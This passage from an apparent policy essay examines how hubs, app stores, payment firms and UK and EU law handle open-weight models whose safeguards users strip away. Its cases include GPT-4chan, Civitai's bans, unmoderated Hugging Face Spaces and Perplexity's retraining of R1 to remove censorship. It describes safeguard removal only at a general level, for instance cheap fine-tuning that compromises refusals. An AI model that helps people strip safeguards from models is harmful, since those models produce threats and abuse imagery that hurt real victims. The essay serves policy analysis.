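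Critics wanted stricter limits. In the discussion on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* page, one proposed copying the rules for medical datasets, which require researchers to apply for access and, in one case, to pass a research ethics course first. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever* reports that João Gui, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, favored removing the weights completely because people had already downloaded them over a thousand times.

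Hugging Face then blocked all downloads indefinitely and worked on a "gating" system that would admit only researchers. Delangue announced on 7 June 2022 that a first version was running, according to Fortune's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan by Yannic Kilcher draw ethics questions* (2022). Hugging Face considers it misuse to deliberately use the model to generate harmful content on websites that prohibit bots, according to its page *Access to this model has been disabled*.

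Kilcher challenged his critics to name a concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible but an older model, or a simple database of swear words, did not. Kapoor and colleagues proposed this same marginal-risk test two years later. He had a point about individual insults, which anyone can write. But a list of swear words can't keep up an argument with thousands of strangers at once, which was the kind of harm that worried Kirk and colleagues.

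The restriction prevented new downloads from the main hub but did not affect copies people had already downloaded. AI Business reports that the repository was also on GitHub. Hugging Face also had unusual advantages in this case, because the model was famous and its author had used his own name and described its purpose in a video. A similar model with a dull name and an anonymous author would probably have attracted no attention.

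### When a hub also runs the models

Hugging Face runs models as well as distributing them. Its "Spaces" are demos that let visitors use a model in a web browser without installing it, so they could in principle have the same filters as a commercial chatbot. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation by the European watchdog AI Forensics, found that most do not have them.

The investigators examined almost 500 Spaces. Only about 15 (3 percent) showed any sign of checking the model's output, and none checked users' prompts or uploaded images, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces could readily be used to remove a woman's clothes in a picture.

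AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content, and recorded what people asked for. It classed 73 percent of the requests as sexual. Of those, 83 percent, or about six in ten of all requests, were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. Nearly 7 percent of the sexual requests involved a minor.

People who try an image-editing demonstration are not typical of Hugging Face's users, and language models may attract different requests. The audit is still informative about channels in general, because an inference host's ability to see requests helps only if someone looks at them. Hugging Face had delegated Tier Two of the three-tier framework to its own users by leaving moderation to whoever created each Space.

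According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image-editing tools. The company also reportedly claimed that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That is plausible for software that many people wrote in different ways, but less convincing for a handful of popular Spaces, which Hugging Face could require to have filters before it ranks or recommends them. Hassan asked whether the company had tried filtering prompts or scanning outputs, and what had prevented it.

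Dedicated inference hosts seem more selective about language models, since OpenRouter's catalog contains almost no uncensored ones. The hosts listed there may have refused such models or seen too little demand for them. Either way, a person who wants an altered model usually has to run it herself or find someone less well known to run it.

General cloud companies can also refuse customers, though they rarely explain how they decide. Gillespie and colleagues note that these companies tend to claim neutrality while reserving the right to drop a client for a wide range of reasons. After a customer complaint, Microsoft appeared to threaten to ban Gab, a right-wing social network, from its cloud. It apologized for the confusion but later urged Gab to leave. That pressure did not keep Gab out of AI. By 2023, according to Kirk and colleagues, Gab was advertising its own image generator and had said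 it wanted to train a "Christian LLM".

### App stores and devices

An app store can decide whether a company that depends on it survives. Fling, a 2014 app for sending photos to strangers, soon filled up with pornographic images that men used to harass women, and Apple removed it. Gillespie and colleagues recount that Fling had a full-time team working against these images and tried to build a version that would meet Apple's guidelines, but the app never recovered. Apple could presumably also remove a companion app that encouraged dependency or a chatbot with an extremist persona.

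Apple would have less control over an app that works with any model the user loads into it, because the user hasn't yet chosen the model when the store reviews the app. To stop people from using altered models through a chat app like Telegram, Apple would have to put pressure on Telegram as a whole.

Device makers could go further by deciding which models a machine may run. Casper and colleagues discuss "hardware locking", in which a developer ties a model to specific, secure hardware that certifies it before running it. They doubt that it would help outside niche applications, because it requires highly specialized equipment and models change constantly. Tse and colleagues consider related methods promising but say nobody has demonstrated them on the largest models. Locking would also apply only to models released in locked form, so an ordinary laptop would still run the unlocked models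 people already have.

### Payment companies and Civitai

Payment companies know less about models than any other channel, but in 2025 they forced one of the biggest changes so far. Civitai is a site where people share image and video models, including many fine-tuned to reproduce a particular person's appearance. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a small number of models produced a disproportionate share of the sexual AI videos online, and that a few platforms, including Civitai, distributed most of their variants.

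Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. The processors didn't need to inspect any models, because a company will usually change its rules if it would otherwise be unable to accept customers' payments.

Many of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* relies on research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who gave the publication a spreadsheet of the deleted models. Most bore the names of female celebrities or lesser-known internet personalities. People had re-uploaded them under generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. A separate website helped people who already knew about the collection locate them.

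The ban therefore made the models harder to find but didn't destroy them. That may have stopped many casual users, since someone who once typed a name into Civitai's search box now had to know that a hidden collection existed. To measure how much use fell, someone would have to compare downloads before and after the move, rather than count the surviving files.

Pressure from payment companies also works only on businesses that need payments. A hobbyist who gives models away has no payments to cut off, although the site that stores the files may.

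### Recognizing a model that has moved

The spreadsheet from Zurich also contained a hash for each deleted model. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. If Civitai and Hugging Face shared a list of hashes, Hugging Face could recognize an exact copy of a banned model when somebody uploaded it. Gillespie and colleagues describe how social media companies already share a database of material that at least one of them has identified as terrorist propaganda.

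A hash can't identify a modified copy, because even a small change to the file produces a different code. Casper and colleagues discuss two kinds of technique that might:

- Model watermarking puts a distinctive signal into the weights or the model's behavior, which an investigator can later look for. Evaluations suggest that current watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as compression or further training.
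- Heritage inference compares the weights of two models and estimates whether one descends from the other. It needs no preparation by the developer, but it works poorly for models that somebody has made by merging several others, or by training a new model to imitate an old one.

Heritage inference would be expensive to use on a whole hub. Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving every day. But a single comparison is cheap, and a hub that only wants to keep out known violators doesn't need a complete family tree. As a hypothetical example, if 2,000 models arrive in a day and the hub has a list of 50 banned ones, it needs

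2,000 × 50 = 100,000 comparisons a day

Tracing could also help restore licenses to modified models. Tse and colleagues report that when people modify a model and upload the result, the restrictions on its use often don't carry over reliably. A hub that recognized the original model could reattach its license. That would at least inform honest users of the restrictions, though others might ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited.

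Knowing a model's ancestry doesn't show whether it has lost its safeguards. A medical assistant and a model altered to write threats may descend from the same original, so a hub would still have to test how each behaves. It would also need to allow for errors, because a false match could lead it to remove an innocent person's work.

### Releasing a model in stages

Hubs and hosts have an easier job if they receive a model after its developer has seen how people misuse it. In a staged release, the developer opens access gradually and watches what happens at each step. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the open-weight framework with Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, did this with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of harmful uses. According to the framework, Z.AI first gave the model to security partners it had vetted, who tested it in controlled settings. It then broadened access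 and offered an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

While a model is available only through an API, its developer has the same controls as for any hosted model and can still decide not to publish the weights. Once it publishes them, it loses those controls and keeps only what it learned during the API stage.

Some designs would extend the intermediate stage. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model between the user's device and the company's server, so that neither part works alone. But an attacker might reconstruct the missing part, and researchers don't know how much harder that becomes when the company holds back a larger share of the model. The two parts also have to communicate constantly, which slows the model down. The company could instead publish the model in encrypted form, but existing methods can handle only models with tens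 of millions of parameters, while typical altered models have billions.

Developers rarely used staged release in 2025, or at least rarely reported it. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models and found no mention of staged release or tracing. One of the ten was GLM-4.5, an earlier model from Z.AI, so that company's practice seems to have changed. A developer's caution has limited effect if its rivals do not share it because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want developers to base each model's openness on its demonstrated safety.

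### Copies, private exchanges and other countries

Even after a careful release, nobody can recall the copies of a model that people already have, though Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when a service stops offering it. A typical altered model, once compressed, fits on a cheap memory stick, so two friends can exchange it by hand without using any distribution channel.

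A hub abroad may keep offering a model that domestic hubs have removed, and a government can respond by blocking that hub. China did something like this in 2023, when Hugging Face became inaccessible there without a virtual private network, which disguises where a user is connecting from. In *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, L-Squared took the block as a sign that the authorities were restricting open-source platforms despite their importance for research. The block made a large collection of mostly legitimate models harder to reach, along with any harmful ones.

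China has since regulated hosted personas directly. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. Both companies could do this because they ran the agents themselves. But Alibaba also publishes the popular open-weight Qwen models, so a user who lost a custom companion on its service could try to recreate it at home with Qwen. Nobody appears to have measured how many people have done so.

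### How much reach a refusal removes

Since no channel can prevent all use of a model, it makes more sense to ask how many users a refusal would stop. Suppose that a share q of a model's users would get it through a particular channel, and that a share d of those find it elsewhere when the channel refuses. Then

reduction in users = q × (1 − d)

Suppose a model would have 10,000 users, 8,000 of whom would find it on one hub. If that hub refuses to host it and a quarter of those 8,000 get it elsewhere, the model will have 4,000 users, a 60 percent reduction.

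Altered language models are a promising target by this measure, because models from five accounts made up about 60 percent of the downloads in Sokhansanj's study. If Hugging Face had closed those accounts and half of the demand for their models had moved elsewhere, downloads would have fallen by about 30 percent. This is a rough estimate, since other uploaders might quickly have replaced those five.

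Small obstacles can reduce use even if a channel can't inspect what it carries. WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so it can't check them for false rumors. In 2018 it cut the number of times a user could forward a message from 20 to five and labeled forwarded messages. Gillespie and colleagues report that the company claimed some of these measures reduced forwarding by 25 percent worldwide, but that outside researchers can't verify this. A hub could similarly leave an altered model out of its search results and recommendations without deleting it.

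How much a given reduction helps depends on who gives up. A person who wants to harass someone on impulse may stop when the first search fails, which prevents some harm. But nearly all determined attackers will probably keep looking, and perhaps so will nearly all lonely users who have lost a companion. Enforcement through distribution channels is therefore more useful against widespread, casual abuse than against rare catastrophes or deep attachments.

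### Who gave these companies the authority?

Distribution channels become more effective as more of them refuse the same things, because a rejected user has fewer places to go. That lack of alternatives also worries people who care about free expression. Gillespie and colleagues observe that losing one service may matter little to a speaker, while losing all of them at once begins to approach censorship. Agreement among companies may narrow everyone's choices in the same way, but if they all decide differently and without explanation, people with controversial views can't predict what will happen to them.

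This problem is especially personal when the AI is someone's adviser, because a few private firms could decide which religious or political outlook it may have. Nobody elected these firms, and most users have never read their rules. Companies that supply services to the platforms are even harder to hold to account. People whose models disappeared from Civitai could complain to Civitai, but they had no contract with the payment companies that had demanded the change.

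Hugging Face's decisions have also looked uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* appeared a few weeks after the company confirmed that China had blocked its site. Whatever the reason for the removals, users would have had trouble predicting whether a model of another politician could stay.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which The Next Web reported in September 2026, gives one company control over more of the stack. Nvidia sells the chips that many models run on and publishes its own open-weight models, so it now has a commercial interest in some of the disputes Hugging Face must resolve. Nvidia promised to leave Hugging Face open, according to The Next Web, but that promise doesn't settle which models "open" should include.

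Defenders of channel enforcement can reply that published rules and appeals would constrain these companies. Hugging Face already has some of both. People can contest a decision by email, and the company promises to review each complaint diligently and respond, according to ConductAtlas. In the GPT-4chan case, Delangue explained his reasons in public, critics and the author argued with him on the model's page, and the company changed its decision.

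These constraints are weaker than they sound. ConductAtlas notes that the clause allowing Hugging Face to act outside its listed categories sets no criteria or procedure and requires no notice. An uploader can hardly show that the company broke a rule that lets it decide case by case. Hugging Face also hears appeals against its own decisions, and a little-known model is unlikely to draw the kind of public debate that GPT-4chan did. An independent appeals body would help, as would requiring the company to publish the reason for each removal.

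The objection is also stronger against some limits than others. When all channels refuse a model built to write threats of violence, they enforce a restriction that legislators already made, and the main danger is that they will misapply it. When they all refuse an adviser that never presents opposing views, they turn one provider's Tier Two preference into a rule for everybody, with no law behind it. The same could happen to the blunt religious adviser, which her current provider allows. She can manage if one company rejects it, as long as another will carry it.

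## What does the law require of someone who modifies or runs a model?

Kirk and colleagues made the model provider responsible for building Tier One into a model, but the laws behind that tier also apply directly to people. Removing a model's refusals doesn't change what its user may lawfully do. What she may do depends on whom each law targets, and there are four possibilities:

- The original developer trains the model and publishes it.
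- The modifier fine-tunes the model or alters it in some other way.
- The possessor keeps a copy of the altered model.
- The user of the output sends, publishes or keeps what the model produces.

Someone who alters a model at home and uses it there is the last three at once.

Criminal law has mostly targeted the person who uses a model's output. In the UK, a 1994 amendment extended the law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs however they were made, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The law therefore covered AI images decades before anyone could generate them. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI-CSAM)* explains that the method of creation is irrelevant and that possessing or distributing the image is enough to commit the offence. Manx Radio reported that Hugh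 Nelson was sentenced to 18 years in prison for creating AI-generated abuse images that police linked to real children. He would have been guilty whether or not his software had working safeguards.

Laws that target the developer, the modifier or the possessor are newer. They are meant to prevent harm before anyone produces the output.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, roughly the company or person that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Providers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

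Article 53(2) of the Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer also can't make money from access to the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses the exemption if it gives a model to hobbyists but charges commercial users, or if it collects personal data in return for access, unless it collects the data strictly for security.

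The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning risks from the most capable models that could spread widely through society. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* explains that the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its training data. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model against attacks and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release. The code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model.

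None of these duties requires a model below the systemic-risk threshold to refuse anything, so the developer of a small open-weight model could comply with this part of the AI Act without implementing any of Tier One.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A person who modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the new version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

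Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives two approaches to estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. For a language model, the usual approximation from the architecture is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats.

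Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama-3-8B:

original training = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

One-third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Now suppose that the user who wants a religious adviser fine-tunes this model on 10,000 sample answers of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 15 million tokens:

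fine-tuning = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁷) = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Her fine-tuning uses one-millionth of the original compute. To reach the threshold, she would need about 333,000 times as much, which means training on 5 trillion tokens. That is almost 17,000 times the 300 million tokens used in the longest attack in the study by O'Brien and colleagues.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, the threshold becomes one-third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and one-third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Her fine-tuning would still use about 46,000 times less compute than the lower threshold.

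The high compute threshold exempts people whom there is no reason to regulate, such as a shop owner who trains a model to answer customers politely. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification weakens a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safeguards for less than a dollar, while a company could spend millions teaching a model Icelandic without making it more dangerous.

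CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third threshold as only a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. On that reading, the Commission could argue that someone who stripped the safeguards from a very capable model had significantly changed its systemic risk, even if they used hardly any compute. The Commission seems unlikely to argue this, because its FAQ presents the threshold as the deciding condition.

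Crossing the threshold with an ordinary model would not restore the lost safeguards, because the new provider's duties cover only the modification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, those duties are limited to three things: documentation of the modification, a summary of the added training data and a copyright policy. Someone who modifies a model with systemic risk and crosses the threshold takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. A person who keeps her modified model at home probably has no provider duties, because she has not put it on the market.

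### The EU bans from December 2026

A July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The bans apply regardless of compute, so they cover small image models as well as large ones.

The Act's prohibitions apply to anyone who puts an AI system on the market, brings it into service or uses it. But Article 2(10) exempts individuals from a user's duties under the Act when they use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The new bans should therefore mainly affect companies that offer "nudification" services, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, and organizations that use such systems. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague on his own computer would be subject to national criminal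 law instead.

Laws on sexual deepfakes still vary across Europe. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize publishing such deepfakes without the subject's consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. It does not require member states to punish someone who makes one and shows it to nobody.

### A British offence of possessing the model

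The UK has gone further by making it an offence to possess certain models. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 72 creates an offence, for England and Wales, of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "thing" for use in creating sexual abuse images of children. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the term should cover a file of model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Separate sections create similar offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

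The offence was not yet in force as of the late August 2026 update to the government's legislation website. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State must set the start date for England and Wales, while the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own.

Before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the law punished people for child abuse images but not for the models that produce them. In a factsheet on the Act (2026), the government explains that offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, then sell the trained models to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks this material online, found an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced 128 named victims. Each copy of such a model can keep producing new images even if police delete all the earlier ones.

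Rules against possessing a tool are rare, but there are others like this one. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess an article, including a computer program, for use in fraud. A scammer's altered language model could presumably count as such an article.

The new offence includes defenses for people who had no cause to suspect what they possessed, and for people who received a model without asking for it and did not keep it unreasonably long. The operator of a site that stores users' files commits no offence if it did not know what a file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Ministers can also allow organizations to possess these models for testing.

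The government says that the offence will not criminalize AI developers, because it targets people who optimize models specifically to create abuse material. It is harder to say whether the offence covers someone who alters an image model so that it refuses nothing, perhaps to make adult pornography, if the altered model can also produce abuse images of children. A court would have to decide whether that person had adapted the model "for use" in creating such images.

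The offence covers only image generators. Kirk and colleagues put written child sexual abuse material in Tier One as well, but a person would not commit this offence by possessing a language model trained to write it.

Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult or to request its creation, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). Further offences cover making or supplying the tools, according to the title of the Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). A person who only keeps such a tool is therefore in a different legal position from one who keeps a generator of child abuse images.

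### What a license adds

Most Tier Two limits are not backed by criminal law, so a developer that has published its weights can rely only on its license to enforce them.

Alibaba published Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model with 38.4 million downloads, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows people to use and modify the model for any purpose. Meta's Llama licenses include an acceptable use policy that prohibits threatening and harassing people, among other things. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, are meant to keep restrictions in place when a model is passed on. The research project BigScience used one in 2022 for its language model BLOOM, requiring anyone who passed on the model or a modified version to impose the same restrictions on the next person.

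To enforce such a license against an individual, a developer would first have to learn what she was doing on her own computer. It would then have to show that the license bound her, although she might have downloaded a renamed copy without seeing the terms. Copyright could bind her even without her agreement, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a machine calculated them. To award damages, a court would have to estimate the developer's loss, which is probably close to zero if her private chatbot is more partisan than the license allows.

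No developer appears to have sued a private individual for breaking a use restriction in a model license. The best-known alleged breach, the Chinese military use of Meta's models that Özcan and colleagues cite, did not involve a private user.

A use restriction can still influence people and organizations that have something to lose by breaking it. A hospital or software company, for example, will usually read a license and follow it because its customers, insurers and lawyers expect it to.

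### The three requests under the law

Threats against a neighbor, request (c), remain illegal even when the model no longer refuses to write them. Section 181 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a message threatening death or serious harm if the sender intends the recipient to fear that someone will carry out the threat, or is reckless about causing that fear. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court allowed states to punish threats when the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take them as threats of violence. Both rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the words.

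But these laws apply to communicating a threat, while a model's refusal prevents the user from generating one. If a user has her model write a threatening letter and then deletes it, she has probably committed no crime. The laws therefore allow novelists to generate threatening letters for their villains, but can't be used to stop a user before she sends one.

The adviser that never presents opposing views, request (b), is generally lawful. A person may choose to read only newspapers she agrees with, and no general law requires her software to be more balanced. If the adviser encouraged violence or helped with a crime, the ordinary rules on those acts would apply.

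Banning such advisers would be particularly difficult in the United States. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that the state could not punish a man merely for possessing obscene material in his own home. The Court later allowed states to ban the possession of child pornography, even at home. The Court has not decided how far a model's answers count as protected speech, but a law that dictated which opinions a citizen's private software must express would invite a challenge.

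European law allows more restrictions. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive information and ideas, but a government may restrict that right if it shows that the restriction is lawful, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. A ban on private one-sided advice would be hard to justify as necessary. A government could more easily require a large hosted service to offer balanced answers, because that rule would regulate a business rather than private conversations. China's rules on human-like services also apply to the companies that offer them.

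The blunt religious adviser, request (a), is lawful too, and freedom of religion gives her user an additional protection.

The table shows whom the rules target.

| | Original developer | Modifier | Possessor | User of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with fewer duties for open source | Rarely, because of the compute threshold | No | No |
| EU bans from December 2026 | If it supplies a banned system | If she supplies a banned system | No | Mainly professional users |
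| UK offence on child abuse image generators, once in force | Only if it made the model for that use | Yes | Yes | Older laws cover the images |
| UK offence of sending threats | No | No | No | Yes |
| Use-restricted license | Sets the terms | If the terms bind her | If the terms bind her | If the terms bind her |

Tier One limits survive best when they correspond to a crime someone commits with the output, such as sending threats, possessing abuse images or publishing terrorist propaganda. Some laws apply even to private text. Under section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, a person can go to prison for possessing a document likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, so keeping bomb-making instructions from a home model could be illegal. Tier One limits are weakest where the law punishes only what someone does after getting the model's answer, because the user can then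 lawfully obtain an answer that every hosted model would refuse.

Tier Two limits disappear more completely. A user who leaves a provider's service for a model with an unrestricted license has no legal or contractual duty to make it present opposing views or avoid flattery.

### How would anyone find out?

Critics can object that these laws have little effect when people use models privately. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can't trace a particular misuse to its source. According to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which relays a Guardian report, a detective also warned that compliance with new British rules on possessing extreme pornography would be hard to monitor. The head of her unit said police must focus on distributors.

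Even a search may miss the evidence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets British border officers require a traveler to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse images. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the scan takes about 15 seconds and compares files with a database of images that police already know. Neither a newly generated image nor the model that made it would match anything in that database.

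The expected punishment for a hidden offence can be tiny:

expected sentence = chance of conviction × length of sentence

If one in 1,000 people who possessed an illegal model received the full five years, the expected sentence would be less than two days. These numbers are invented, but a longer maximum sentence would do little to deter people if almost nobody got caught.

The objection is much weaker when the crime involves another person. The neighbor can take the threat to the police, who look for its sender just as they would if she had written it herself. Someone who sells altered models has to advertise them, and someone who publishes fake nudes leaves them where the victim or her friends may find them.

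Police also find private material while investigating something else. They arrest around 1,000 people a month in England and Wales for online child sexual offences, according to UA.News. If they seize a suspect's computer and find a generator on it, the new offence will let prosecutors charge him for the model as well as any images. A traveler who refuses without a reasonable excuse to unlock a device also risks having officers seize it for a full forensic examination, which can uncover files that the quick scan would miss.

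Even with the new offence, police would have no reason to search the computer of someone who generates abuse images at home, shares them with nobody and never attracts attention for anything else. The offence would let them charge him if they did search it.

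## Are there upper limits that users should be able to remove?

Someone who removes a model's limits may be correcting a mistake in them. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a retrained version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight model R1. Perplexity had retrained it to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese rules.

China requires companies to register a generative AI service with its internet regulator before launching it publicly. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European research institute. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the censorship standards for these services as strict and legally mandated.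 In the three-tier framework, such rules belong to Tier One, which the model provider must build in. DeepSeek built them into its model, as Kirk and colleagues ask of a model provider, but a company further downstream removed them.

### What Perplexity changed

eWeek gives an example of the difference. When researchers asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's stock price, the original R1 made no financial prediction and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis, which included the risk that China would retaliate against American companies.

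Perplexity said it had identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It then fine-tuned the model on selected answers. Much of what this changed was probably R1's tendency to avoid the forbidden subjects, because the model already contained a good deal of information about them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on the 99 topics it censored most often. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more words related to the question than the answer did.

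To test R1 1776, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects. Human annotators and other language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitized answer. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for the model, *R1 1776*, reports that the model remained fully "uncensored" and performed on par with the original in math and reasoning.

Outside tests largely support the first claim. *R1dacted* (2025) tested R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored and found none of the censorship patterns it was tracking. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who built a competing version of R1 at Microsoft, tested their model and R1 1776 on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 1776 answered 99.1 percent and Microsoft's model 99.3 percent. Their figures imply that the original answered about 45 percent. They also found that R1 1776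 sometimes gave formulaic answers that were factual but not very relevant.

The claim about general ability is less certain. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the page for the competing model, reports that R1 1776 had "a significant regression" on a Chinese-language math test. Microsoft had a product to promote, but Perplexity's own tests could have missed this kind of side effect.

The old limit also came back by accident. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive topics, but it refused all ten after compression to 8 bits per parameter. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's live service had been using the compressed version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

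That may explain an earlier result from xlr8harder, a pseudonymous developer who put 50 politically sensitive requests to several models. R1 1776 refused many of them when he wrote them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. People who run models at home usually compress them, so some users who downloaded an "uncensored" model may have got the censorship anyway.

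### Whose Tier One was it?

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* treated the retraining as an improvement because models that avoid politically sensitive topics may be less useful outside China. Microsoft's version followed within months, and Multiverse Computing (2025) later offered another. These releases could be read as evidence that people approve of removing a Tier One limit when the limit is bad.

But Kirk and colleagues tie Tier One to a jurisdiction, and American law never banned discussion of Taiwan, so an American who uses R1 1776 removes a limit that never applied to her. A user in China who downloads the same file removes a limit set by her own government, and Microsoft warns that the political answers of its version could conflict with local laws. Her case is the real test of removability, because the framework sorts restrictions by whether they are law, regardless of whether the law deserves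 obedience, and so gives her no way to object.

A hypothetical case shows how much approval of R1 1776 depended on its content. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while American law generally protects it. Suppose an American company retrained a German model to argue that the Holocaust never happened. Like Perplexity, it would be removing a restriction that another country's law requires and its own does not. Most people who welcomed R1 1776 would be appalled. They could point out that Perplexity restored facts while the other company spread a falsehood, and that Germany's elected parliament passed the ban and its Constitutional Court reviewed it. These are good reasons, but they concern the truth of the answers and the origin of the limit, and none follows from a principle that users may remove whatever they dislike.

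### Few people choose a model's values

One argument for letting users remove limits is that the limits reflect the ratings of a few people, a problem Kirk and colleagues call the "tyranny of the crowdworker". These raters must follow the company's guidelines on what counts as a good answer, and some developers publish few details about who the raters were. Kirk and colleagues also cite research in which more training on human feedback led a model to express more polarized views on subjects such as gun rights and immigration, and to favor some religions over others.

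*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that hiring more raters would not remove the problem. If 60 percent of raters like direct answers and 40 percent like careful ones, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because training adjusts scores rather than counting ranked votes. She concludes that every method of combining preferences favors some values over others, so a developer that claims to have found neutral values is mistaken.

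These are strong arguments for a generous Tier Three, but they don't show that users should be able to override Tier One. Gârbacea doesn't think they should. She wants personalized systems that are "bounded enough to preserve universal standards". Models refuse to write death threats for reasons that have little to do with crowdworkers' taste for polite, moderately liberal answers. Perplexity's retraining also had the crowdworker problem, because a team the company assembled decided which 300 subjects mattered, and the company selected the answers.

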